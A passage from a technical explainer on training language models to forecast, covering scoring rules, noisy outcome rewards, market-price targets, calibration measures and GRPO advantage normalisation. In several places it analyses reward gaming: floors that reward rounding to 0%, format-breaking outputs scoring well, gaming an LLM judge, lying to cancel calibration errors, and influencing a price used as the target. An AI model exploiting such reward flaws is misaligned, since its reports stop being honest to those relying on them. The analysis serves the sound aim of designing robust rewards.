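These figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions, so luck with the weather affects them both. If they answered separate sets, the 70% forecaster and the 60% forecaster would each need about 1,600 questions instead of 320. Ye and colleagues' results show how much it helps to compare forecasts on the same questions. On 230 events, the 95% confidence interval for their best model's Brier loss ran from 0.574 to 0.677 (on the scale from 0 to 2). But when they gave one model two different sets of articles for the same questions, a difference of only 0.011 in Brier loss was statistically significant.

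Published comparisons can use far too few questions to support the differences they report. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to research and forecast Polymarket questions, and tested it against Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 of them. The trained model's Brier loss was 0.254 and Claude's was 0.256, which the paper presents as the trained model finishing ahead. If the gap between the two models' scores varied across questions as much as in the 60% and 70% example, an average gap of 0.002 would need about 8,000 questions to reach 1.96 standard errors. The gap probably varies more when two models do separate research, which would raise that number. Both models also did slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, while the market price scored 0.189.

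All these calculations require independent questions, but many forecasting questions share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how a forecaster can exploit this by betting on a hidden variable, such as which party wins an election. Suppose 20 questions each have a 90% chance of "yes" if the Republicans win and 10% if the Democrats win, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a loss of 0.25. A gambler who says 90% on every question expects a loss of 0.09 if the Republicans win and 0.73 if they don't. Her average loss is worse, at 0.41, but she beats the honest forecaster about half the time. Adding another 200 questions about the same election wouldn't make that less likely, because her score would still depend on who won. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, and finds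 it unclear whether current language models make such bets.

Repeated forecasts of one event raise the same problem. Ye and colleagues tested 797 forecasts of just 230 events, and their confidence intervals treat each event as one unit. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) likewise counts each market once, which leaves 65 markets about territory and 46 about diplomacy. It describes actual outcomes as a "low-power but genuine" reference.

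### Training on single outcomes

A trainer can update a model a little after each outcome and let the updates add up, without first establishing that one policy beats another. The simplest possible learner stores one number, its forecast, and each day moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards the outcome, which is 1 or 0. This follows the slope of the Brier reward. If the true probability is 70% and the learner starts at 50%, steps of one tenth take it most of the way in about 20 days, but its forecast then keeps fluctuating around 70%, typically by 10 or 11 points. With steps of one hundredth, the forecast fluctuates by only about 3 points but takes about 230 days to get there. If the learner were given the true probability each day instead of the outcome, it could take large steps without these fluctuations.

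Extra rollouts don't average out the luck because all the rollouts on a question share one outcome. Afifi and colleagues trained for 33 steps, with 64 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question. That makes almost 17,000 rollouts but only about 2,100 outcomes. If an unlikely event happens, every rollout that gave it a high probability gets a high reward.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the luck matters. Real events don't come with known probabilities, so Levy used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Each problem stood in for the evidence, and its correct answer stood in for the true probability. Levy trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in three ways. The first version got a reward for being close to the correct answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and drew a random outcome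 from it, so a problem with the answer 60 had a target of 100 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. The third got a reward only for using the right format.

After 512 examples, the version trained on right answers solved about 75% of the problems, and the version trained only on format solved about 67.5%. The version trained on random outcomes averaged about 65% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Levy concluded that the noise usually did harm. The random-outcome version was only one standard deviation below the format-only version, which is too small a gap to establish that, but the random outcomes clearly didn't teach the model much. This fits the sample sizes above, since 512 outcomes are barely enough to tell a 60% forecast from a 70% one even when every question is the same. The test was also strict, because a model that answered 62 instead of 60 would be forecasting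 almost perfectly but would still get the problem wrong.

Levy's attempt with real outcomes went no better. Models with up to 14 billion parameters looked up old versions of Wikipedia pages and predicted the answers to resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. They consistently ended up answering 50% to every question, which is an improvement for a model that starts out confidently wrong but makes no use of evidence.

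In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that these experiments used standard GRPO, which divides the rewards for each question by their spread, and that this weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. When the target is a random outcome, the division can change which report is best, much as meteorologists' skill scores do. When the target is the true probability, it can't, because dividing all the rewards for a question by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The maths experiment was therefore biased against training on random outcomes, by an unknown amount. The division doesn't obviously explain the retreat to 50%, because it made forecasts too extreme when Ye and colleagues tested it.

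Other researchers have trained models successfully on single outcomes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) report in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1. According to Afifi and colleagues, its training set had about 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones, roughly 200 times as many examples as in Levy's maths experiment. Levy, too, thinks models can probably learn from sampled outcomes, but thinks they train orders of magnitude faster on true probabilities.

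Luck may also damage a model's reasoning. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate the probability that the team with the ball would win an American football game. Rewarding each forecast by the game's result failed because the results were too noisy, and training made the model's written reasoning incoherent. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, suggest a possible cause. The reward may encourage the model to explain the result that happened to occur instead of reasoning from the evidence available beforehand.

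### Replacing the outcome with a smoother target

If the trainer knew the true probability p, it could remove all the luck by using −(r − p)² as the reward. This differs from the expected Brier reward only by a constant, so the best report and the average update to the model would be the same. In practice the trainer has to estimate p, and the model will learn any errors in the estimate.

Singh and colleagues estimated p from past games. If teams had the ball with the same lead and time left in 1,000 earlier games and won 720 of them, the target is 72%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, whereas the result of a single game is always 0 or 100%. They also kept the training from changing the model's reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by excluding the reasoning from the update. With direct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

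Singh and colleagues also changed the treatment of reasoning, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the smoother target. A simple table of past results had the same Brier score as the trained model, and the market did slightly better, which they attribute to live information about the game. A target based on past results can discourage a model from using such information. Suppose the model learns that the quarterback has just been injured, so that the true probability is 60%. A reward based on the 72% target penalizes it for saying 60%, whereas a reward based on game results would, on average, favor 60%. A trainer can also only build such a table for events that have happened many times before in similar circumstances, so the method would be of little use for a question about a particular ceasefire.

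Many of those one-off questions have market prices. Levy collected the 512 most traded Polymarket markets, added a short news summary to each question, and rewarded models for matching the current price. The score was the negative cross-entropy, which is the expected logarithmic score if the price is the true probability. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to about −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. But the test also used market prices as its target, so it shows that the models learned to predict prices. It doesn't show whether they would predict events better than Claude.

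The larger models in Levy's experiment did no better after training than the smallest, apparently because the summaries limited their performance. In one case, a summary wrongly implied that a market on whether a ceasefire would be broken had resolved as "yes". The trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was below 1%. A smoother target removes luck from the reward, but the model still lacks any evidence it wasn't given.

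How good does a price have to be? Suppose it is off by 5 percentage points on an event with a true probability of 70%. It is then as close to the truth, on average, as the frequency in about 84 independent repeats of the event:

number of outcomes = p(1 − p) / (error in the price)² = 0.21 / 0.0025 = 84

Over many questions, the direction of the errors in prices matters more than their size. Errors that are too high as often as too low average out, as luck does. But if prices for one kind of question are always 5 points too high, more prices won't correct the error, and outcomes become the better guide after 84 similar questions. With an error of 3 points, that takes 233 questions. Xu et al. describe using prices instead of outcomes as trading variance for bias.

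Prices have systematic errors. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on sports events. Prices matched win frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from them as the contract neared expiry. A trainer who uses prices should therefore take into account when they were recorded.

The bias may be worth accepting for many current models, because they still forecast less accurately than the market they would be imitating. A systematic error of 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier loss, while Afifi and colleagues' trained model had a loss 0.065 higher than the market price's. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap on 126 Polymarket questions, with a loss of 0.134 for the market price and 0.147 for the paper's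 best model.

The bias matters more for a model that might become more accurate than the market. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training only on market predictions makes them hard to surpass, and recommends training on outcomes as well. It mentions an earlier method that accepts a range of forecasts. If the price is 60% and the event happens, any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct. If the range for an event that doesn't happen also starts at the price, a model can be counted as correct every time by copying the price.

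A compromise is to train the model towards a weighted average of the price and the outcome. If the target is 80% price and 20% outcome, the noise from the outcome falls to a fifth of what it was. But when the price is 60% and the true probability is 70%, the best report under a Brier reward is 62%. The trainer could put most of the weight on the price at first, while the model's errors are large, and shift it to the outcome later. Subtracting the market's score from the model's reward instead introduces no bias, but it doesn't reduce this noise either. It corrects for how hard the question was, but the outcome still pushes the report towards 0 or 100%.

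Chai and colleagues replaced the outcome with a judgement of the research itself. Another language model, without access to the outcome, scored each stage of the work for its searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping, and gave −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. They prove that a substitute reward leaves the average training update unchanged and reduces the variance of the updates, provided it equals the expected final reward given the work so far. A judge's marks for good research are not guaranteed to have this property, and if the judge scores confident prose too highly, the model will learn to write it.

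The case for this approach rests partly on a check of 150 attempts by existing models at 30 questions. The models predicted the right outcome about as often when their process contained errors as when it didn't. With only 30 outcomes, however, this check could easily miss a real advantage for sound reasoning.

Replacing the outcome with a market price can also bring back the problem of influence. A forecaster who can't affect the rain may well be able to affect a market's price for rain, if traders read her forecasts. If the farmer pays her for agreeing with tomorrow's price, she can publish an exaggerated forecast and let the traders move the price towards it. The forecaster must therefore have no influence on the price either, and a trainer can ensure this by using a price recorded before anybody sees the model's forecast. The model must not see that price, or it can copy it. Levy found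 the exact price or a figure close to it in eight of 1,024 news summaries, too few to explain the trained models' lead over Claude.

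## Which scoring rule should be the reward?

A trainer who has decided to reward forecasts by their outcomes still has to choose a scoring rule. The same report gets the best expected score under every strictly proper rule, so the choice wouldn't matter for a forecaster who always got her probabilities right. But real forecasters make errors, and the rules penalize those errors differently, so two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can happen even with unlimited data. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer any one strictly proper rule in general. The choice has to depend on what the forecasts are for and how the training works.

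### Which errors cost the most

The theorem behind the stack of coupons, from Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), also shows which errors each rule penalizes most. Each coupon price corresponds to a client who acts whenever the forecast is above some threshold c. For the farmer with the haystack, c is 20%. If he leaves the haystack uncovered and it rains, he loses $80 more than if he had covered it. If he covers it and the day stays dry, he wastes $20. These losses are 1 − c and c as fractions of the haystack's value.

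A proper rule adds up such losses over all thresholds, with a weight w(c) for each:

loss if the event happens = ∫ᵣ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc

loss if it doesn't happen = ∫₀ʳ c w(c) dc

With equal weights, w(c) = 2, the integrals are (1 − r)² and r², which is the Brier loss. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through this calculation and leaves the logarithmic score as an exercise. The weights for the logarithmic score are w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which give −ln r and −ln(1 − r).

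The weights also determine the cost of a wrong report. If the forecaster believes p but reports r, only clients with thresholds between the two change their decisions, so her expected loss rises by

∫ |c − p| w(c) dc, taken between p and r

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) treats this extra loss in the same way, as a function of the weights. Here it is for some particular errors, with the logarithmic loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

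| Belief | Report | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 11% | 0.01 | 0.081 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

Saying 0.1% for an event with a 1% chance understates the risk tenfold. The Brier score penalizes this error less than a hundredth as much as saying 60% for a toss-up, because only 0.9% of the clients have thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, and each of them loses very little. The logarithmic score penalizes it about two thirds as much as the error on the toss-up. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains that the logarithmic score spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)). On that scale, the band from 0.1% to 1% is more than five times as wide as the band from 50% to 60%.

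The loss in the last row is infinite because the weights of the logarithmic score have no finite total (*Every pooling rule has its world*, 2026).

Suppose half the events in a test set have a 50% chance of happening and the other half have a 1% chance. Forecaster A says 55% for the first half and 1% for the second. Forecaster B says 50% and 0.1%. Compared with forecasting the true probabilities, A's error adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier loss on each question it affects, and B's adds 0.00008, so the Brier score ranks B higher. The logarithmic score ranks A higher, because A's error adds 0.005 to the expected loss and B's adds 0.014. An insurer should prefer the logarithmic score, because underestimating a risk tenfold means charging a tenth of the right premium. The Brier score makes more sense for someone betting on close elections.

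### Choosing the weights

A trainer can also use a rule that puts more weight on the thresholds that matter for the decision, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends for medical risk predictions. If doctors order a scan when a patient's risk is above roughly 10%, accuracy near 10% matters more than accuracy near 80%. The rule stays strictly proper as long as every interval of thresholds has some weight. If all the weight were on exactly 10%, the forecast would reveal only which side of 10% the forecaster's belief is on.

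*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a convenient family of weights,

w(c) ∝ c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1)

for an AI agent that forecasts whether it will complete a task. Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, and unequal values give bounded rules that are harsher on one side. The paper says that making α smaller than β, which moves weight to low thresholds, emphasises the mistake of reporting a high chance of success and then failing. For very confident reports, the formulas above imply the opposite. An agent that reports 100% and fails has a loss proportional to α, and one that reports 0% and succeeds has a loss proportional to β. A trainer who mainly wants to discourage confident failures should make α the larger of the two. This makes sense in terms of clients, since those with high thresholds have the most to lose from acting on a false promise of success.

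### Bounded rewards and stable training

The Brier reward always lies between −1 and 0, while the logarithmic reward has no lower limit. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, reports that training was more stable with the Brier score. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, on about 10,000 yes/no questions. Mantic suggests that the bounded reward may have made the training updates less noisy, but the post gives no figures for the comparison and doesn't test the explanation.

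The explanation is plausible, but small rewards alone can't account for the benefit, because a trainer can shrink any reward by multiplying it by a constant. How much reward differences vary between questions matters more. If two rollouts report 0.1% and 10% and the event happens, their logarithmic rewards differ by 4.6. On an ordinary question where two rollouts report 50% and 60%, the difference is only about 0.2, so a single surprise can outweigh some twenty ordinary questions in the same training step. The corresponding Brier differences are 0.19 and about 0.1.

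The logarithmic score's steepness makes it useful for rare events but also hard to train on. If a training set contains few questions with probabilities below 5% or above 95%, the trainer loses little by using the Brier score. Unbounded rules also cause problems when a model both picks an answer and reports its probability, as a later section explains.

### Floors and clipping

Programmers usually avoid infinite penalties by setting a minimum score. When Ye and colleagues tested a logarithmic reward, they raised the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.1% if it was lower, so no forecast could score below ln 0.001, or −6.9. They also proved that this makes the score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 0.05% chance. If it happens, she gets the same score whether she reported 0.05% or 0%. If it doesn't, she scores slightly better with 0%, so she should report 0% instead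 of what she believes.

The problem also affects beliefs somewhat above the floor. At a belief of 0.2%, an honest report has an expected score of −0.0144, and a report of 0% has −0.0138. Rounding down to 0% raises the expected score for every belief below about 0.27%, and rounding up to 100% raises it for every belief above about 99.73%. The gain is at most 0.001 nats, which is much smaller than the noise in training. But a model that learned to round this way would report 0% for both a one-in-a-million event and a one-in-500 event. If it were later scored without the floor, a single wrong report of 0% or 100% would give it a score of negative infinity.

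For yes/no events, the program can easily fix this by clipping the report before applying the ordinary logarithmic score, so that anything below 0.1% becomes 0.1% and anything above 99.9% becomes 99.9%. A forecaster who says 0% then gets the same score as if she had said 0.1%, whatever happens, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. In terms of thresholds, clipping removes the weight below 0.1% and above 99.9% and leaves the rest unchanged. The rule is still proper, but no longer strictly proper, because it gives her no reason to distinguish between beliefs below 0.1%. The Brier score needs neither a floor nor clipping.

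### Whole percentages

Many prompts ask a model for a whole percentage, which limits it to 101 possible answers. Under the Brier score, the best answer is the one nearest to the model's unrounded estimate, and rounding adds at most 0.000025 to its expected loss.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster limited to whole percentages should never report 0% unless she is certain. If she believes the chance is 0.1%, her best report is 1%, which lowers her expected score by 0.0067 nats compared with reporting 0.1%. That is about a third of the loss from reporting 60% for a toss-up. She would also report 1% for an event she believes has a 1% chance, so whole percentages lose much of the precision that a trainer would choose the logarithmic score to get. A trainer who cares about rare events should let the model report decimals or odds such as "1 in 2,000".

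A floor of 0.1% is fairly harmless on this menu because it makes 0% the best report only for beliefs below about 0.43%, which is close to ordinary rounding.

### Unreadable answers

A language model sometimes produces no usable probability, and the trainer still has to give that output a reward. Under a Brier reward, zero is the score for a perfect forecast, so giving zero to unusable outputs would teach the model to write gibberish. A reward of −0.25, the score for saying 50%, is also too high, because an overconfident model whose forecasts average −0.3 could raise its reward by breaking the format instead of improving its forecasts.

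The safe choice is to give an unusable answer a reward no higher than the worst score for a readable forecast, which is −1 for a yes/no question. Ye and colleagues do this by giving an unusable answer −2 on their scale, where the Brier loss runs from 0 to 2. They subtract up to one more point for faults in the answer's format and up to half a point for calls to tools that don't exist. They prove that these deductions don't change which policy is best, provided some policy can make the best possible forecasts and pass every format check. The deductions can still change individual training steps.

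A much harsher penalty for unreadable answers would cause other problems. Suppose eight rollouts answer the same question, seven of them score about −0.2, and the trainer gives the unreadable one −10. The average is then about −1.4, so all seven readable forecasts score far above it, and the differences between them hardly matter. With a penalty of −1, the average is −0.3, much closer to the readable scores. No penalty works well with the logarithmic score if it has no floor or clipping, because a readable report of 0% can score minus infinity, which makes an unreadable answer safer.

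### Why not reward calibration directly?

A model is well calibrated if, for example, its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gaps between that probability and the observed frequency. One objection to rewarding low ECE, though it may seem a simpler way to get a calibrated model, is that the forecaster who says "30%" every morning would earn the highest reward if the event happened on 30% of days.

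Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition that makes the objection precise. For any proper rule,

expected loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

where discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty is the loss from always stating the base rate. A proper rule already penalizes miscalibration. Rewarding calibration alone would drop the credit for discrimination.

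In finite samples, ECE can even favour a forecaster who always reports the base rate over one who reports the true probabilities. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows these probabilities and reports them honestly almost never gives the same number twice. Each forecast therefore forms its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 100%, and her ECE averages about 0.48. Someone who always says 50% has one group, and with 1,000 events her ECE averages about 0.013. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, with a loss of 0.241 for the honest forecaster and 0.250 for the other.

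Researchers usually put similar forecasts into bins to avoid groups of one. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the paper's example, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 1,000 events and ten bins, an honest forecaster has an average ECE of about 0.03 from sampling noise alone. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an average of about 0.01, because all the events fall in one bin, where more of the noise cancels. But the honest forecasts are far more useful, with a Brier loss of 0.167 against 0.25. When Lu and colleagues compared image classifiers, switching from 5 bins to 2,000 reversed the relationship between the standard measure of calibration error and predictive quality.

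A forecaster who learns the outcomes as she goes can cheat more directly. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that works like this. She forecasts 100 coin tosses, then 100 events she knows won't happen and 100 she knows will. The coin lands heads 54 times. If she is honest throughout, her 50% forecasts are off by 4 percentage points, and her ECE is 0.013. If she instead says 50% for eight of the events she knows won't happen, then 54 of the 108 events she gave a 50% chance happen, and her ECE is zero. Each of those eight lies would add 0.25 to her Brier penalty.

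### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if honest forecasts minimize its expected value, at least approximately. They also require the measure to approach zero as the sample grows if the forecasts are calibrated, but not if they are miscalibrated. The Brier score is truthful, but it doesn't approach zero for all calibrated forecasts. An honest forecaster of fair coin tosses has a loss of 0.25 however many tosses she forecasts. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), honest forecasts minimize expected loss under each proper rule separately, but not when the forecaster is scored by whichever rule makes her look worst.

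Haghtalab and colleagues propose measuring calibration on a random subset of the forecasts. The forecaster in the coin example then doesn't know which of her earlier errors will count, so she can't reliably cancel them. An honest forecaster's error under this measure isn't always the lowest achievable, but it is never more than a constant multiple of the lowest.

When all the forecasts come before any of the outcomes, exact truthfulness is possible. Hartline and colleagues draw a random boundary between 0 and 100% and split the T forecasts into those below it and those above it. In each of the two bins they add up r − y over all the forecasts and square the total. They then add the two squares, divide by T², and average over all possible boundaries. If the events are independent, the expected result is

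(the same calculation with true probabilities in place of outcomes) + (1/T²) Σ p(1 − p)

This resembles the split of the Brier loss. The left part is zero for honest reports, and no report can change the right part. The usual squared calibration error lacks this property because it divides each bin's total by the number of forecasts in the bin. The noise then grows with the number of bins a forecaster uses, so she can improve her score by putting all her forecasts in one bin.

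Lu and colleagues extended the method to questions with several possible answers. They found that it needs a correction when it covers only the probability of the model's top answer, because the event being tested changes when the model changes its top answer.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can meet all the requirements exactly when forecasts are made one at a time and each outcome is known before the next forecast. Suppose a forecaster honestly gives each of ten coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, and all ten come up tails. She now looks badly miscalibrated. If the next ten events are certain to happen, she can look perfectly calibrated by still saying 50%, because ten of the twenty events she gave a 50% chance will have happened. Ten tails in a row has a chance of only 1 in 1,024, and in general the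 unavoidable incentive to lie can be made extremely small. Gokul and colleagues do this by ignoring calibration errors small enough to be sampling noise and then adding a little Brier loss.

These measures are better suited to checking a model than to training it. For 1,000 events with true probabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, honest forecasts have an expected error of 0.00017 on Hartline and colleagues' measure, and a constant forecast of 50% has 0.00025. Honest forecasts do better on average, but the whole batch produces only one number. For the constant forecaster, that number typically varies by about 0.00035 from batch to batch, which is more than the difference between the two expected errors. The Brier score gives a separate reward for each forecast, and the average difference between these two forecasters reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 20 events.

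## How does a scoring rule become a training signal for a language model?

Language models learn from a scoring rule before anyone asks them for a forecast. In the first stage of training, a developer trains the model to predict text that people have already written, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Its reward is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Developers usually flip the sign and call the result the cross-entropy loss.

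The model can't influence these outcomes, because the author finished the text before training began. Its earlier predictions don't affect later outcomes either. Suppose a text begins "It rained all day", and the model expects "snowed" after "It". The next prediction still starts from "It rained", because the program takes the context from the text, not from the model's guess. This changes when the model writes its own text, because each word it produces becomes part of the context for the next.

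The log score of a text is the sum of the log scores of its tokens, because the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log score depends only on the probability of the text that occurred. Other rules are much harder to apply to whole texts. The Brier score, for example, depends on the probability of every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens.

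Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, get around this by applying the Brier or spherical score to each token separately. A model that gives honest probabilities for every next token also gives honest probabilities for whole texts, so the sum of the token scores is still strictly proper. Replacing the logarithmic score this way, with no other change to the settings, substantially improved their models' translations and summaries. These tests measured the quality of the writing and did not check whether the probabilities were honest.

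Shao and colleagues also found a weakness in the Brier and spherical scores. Suppose there are 100 possible tokens, and the right probabilities are 90.1% for one and 0.1% for each of the others. A model that gives the first token 100% has an infinite expected loss under the logarithmic score. Its expected loss is only about 0.01 higher than that of the right probabilities under the Brier score, and about 0.0001 higher under the spherical score, so these two scores give the model little incentive to learn the small probabilities.

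### When the network computes the probability

Next-token training works by differentiating the score. A trainer can do the same for forecasts if the network computes the probability as a number. For a yes/no event, the network usually produces a number z of any size and converts it into a report between 0 and 1 with r = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The rate at which the score rises as z rises is then

logarithmic score: y − r

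Brier score: 2(y − r) × r(1 − r)

The program computes how each of the network's parameters affects z and adjusts them all slightly in the direction that raises the score. If the model reports 60% for events that happen 70% of the time, the logarithmic score pushes z up by 0.4 when the event happens and down by 0.6 when it doesn't, so the average push is 0.1 upwards. The average push is zero only when the model reports 70%.

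The Brier score's extra factor, r(1 − r), is almost zero when r is close to 0 or 1. If the model reports 99.9% and the event doesn't happen, the logarithmic score pushes z down by 0.999 and the Brier score by only 0.002. A Brier loss trained in this way therefore corrects the worst errors most slowly.

Two recent projects use the sum of the two scores, which is also strictly proper. Both train "typed decision models", which receive a question with a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed to route court documents in Portuguese to the right office. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a model that passes each question through the same layers up to eight times and is scored on its probabilities after every pass. When a question lacks the evidence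 needed to answer it, the training target for the *SanSi* model is an equal probability for every option. When people disagreed about the answer, the target is the share of people who chose each option.

A proper loss doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts on new questions. On questions with several options, the model that Antunes and colleagues trained had an average confidence of 86.5% but was right 67.8% of the time. They then rescaled its probabilities using a separate set of questions, which lowered its average confidence to 69.8% and its expected calibration error from 0.188 to 0.033. This correction did not carry over to other subject matter, and it made the model's logarithmic score worse on public datasets.

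### When the model writes the probability

A model that reasons before it forecasts may write several paragraphs and end with "70%". Trainers can't differentiate the score with respect to those words, because a word can't change by a small amount, so they treat the whole rollout, including the final number, as one action and use a policy gradient.

This involves two different probabilities. One is the 70% that the model wrote. The other is the probability that the model would write "70%" and not some other number, which we can call π(r). The policy gradient changes the second. For each rollout, the program computes

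S(r, y) × ∇ ln π(r)

where ∇ ln π(r) is the change to the model's parameters that would make this rollout more likely. Averaged over rollouts and outcomes, the result points in the direction that raises the model's expected score fastest. Under a strictly proper rule, the average update therefore favours the honest number.

The two routes are closely related. Suppose a network gives probability r_a to each option a, and the program samples one option according to those probabilities. It then rewards the network with y_a − r_a, where y_a is 1 if the sampled option was right and 0 if it was wrong. Because r_a × ∇ ln r_a is the same as ∇ r_a, the average update is

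Σ r_a (y_a − r_a) ∇ ln r_a = Σ (y_a − r_a) ∇ r_a = −½ ∇ Σ (r_a − y_a)²

This is half the update a trainer would get by differentiating the Brier score directly. Antunes and colleagues state this identity and credit it to the developer of an open decision model.

For example, suppose the network gives rain 70% and it rains. In 70% of cases the program samples "rain", for a reward of 0.3, which pushes z up by 0.09. In the other 30% it samples "dry", for a reward of −0.3, which makes "dry" less likely and pushes z up by 0.21. The average push is 0.126. The formula for the Brier score above also gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.126. (The identity has a factor of a half because it adds up the squared errors for both options, which doubles the yes/no loss.)

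The identity holds only if the program treats the computed reward as a fixed number. The average reward for a yes/no event is (p − r)(2r − 1). When the true probability p is 70%, this is highest at a report r of 60%. A trainer who searched for the network with the highest average reward would therefore get dishonest forecasts, although the policy gradient update leads to honest ones. Leaving out the subtraction would be worse. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward would be the linear score, and the network would learn to report 100% for whichever option is more likely.

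Sampling is necessary when the trainer learns only about the option the model chose. If an office sends a document to one department, it finds out whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the office doesn't learn which one was. In forecasting, once the trainer knows whether it rained, it can calculate the score every possible forecast would have received. Sampling then only adds noise for a network that outputs probabilities directly. It is useful for forecasting because it can also train the searches and reasoning that come before the forecast.

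Another limitation is that the model learns only from numbers it samples, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If the model writes "90%" in every rollout, the program has no other number to compare that with, however wrong 90% is.

### One training step on a forecasting question

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy gradient method for training models to reason, samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares their rewards. Suppose the rollouts give the three forecasts from the first section, 50%, 70% and 90%, when the true probability of rain is 70%. The same outcome determines all three rewards. If it rains, the Brier rewards are −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, and if it stays dry they are −0.25, −0.49 and −0.81.

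The program then subtracts the group's average reward, which is −0.12 on a wet day and −0.52 on a dry one. The result is called the rollout's advantage:

| Report | Advantage if it rains | Advantage if it stays dry | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 |
| 70% | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 |
| 90% | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 |

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative one less likely. Over many similar questions, only the 70% forecast becomes more likely.

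Without the subtraction, all three rewards would be negative whatever the weather, so the program would lower the probability of every rollout it sampled, and more so on dry days. These effects cancel out on average, but they make the updates noisier. Subtracting the group average reduces this noise by removing the luck that the rollouts share.

The program can safely subtract the group average for the same reason that a farmer can safely subtract another forecaster's score. The group average includes the rollout's own reward, but this only makes each advantage two thirds as large as it would be if the program subtracted the average of the other two rewards. For a group of G rollouts the factor is 1 − 1/G, and Ye and colleagues prove that it applies exactly for any number of possible outcomes. The average update points in the same direction and is smaller by this factor.

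Other methods use different baselines. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, which avoids the factor. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction.

In each of these methods, a lucky outcome can also reward bad reasoning. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. If a model uses a poor argument to reach a 90% forecast of rain and it rains, the update makes both the argument and the forecast more likely. This may help explain why training on single game results damaged the football model's written reasoning. When Singh and colleagues left the reasoning out of the update, the model's forecasts still followed from that reasoning.

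### Why dividing by the spread breaks the rule

Standard GRPO has one more step. After subtracting the average, the program divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.10 if it rains and 0.23 if it stays dry, so the advantages become:

| Report | Advantage if it rains | Advantage if it stays dry | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
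| 50% | −1.34 | +1.16 | −0.59 |
| 70% | +0.27 | +0.12 | +0.22 |
| 90% | +1.07 | −1.28 | +0.36 |

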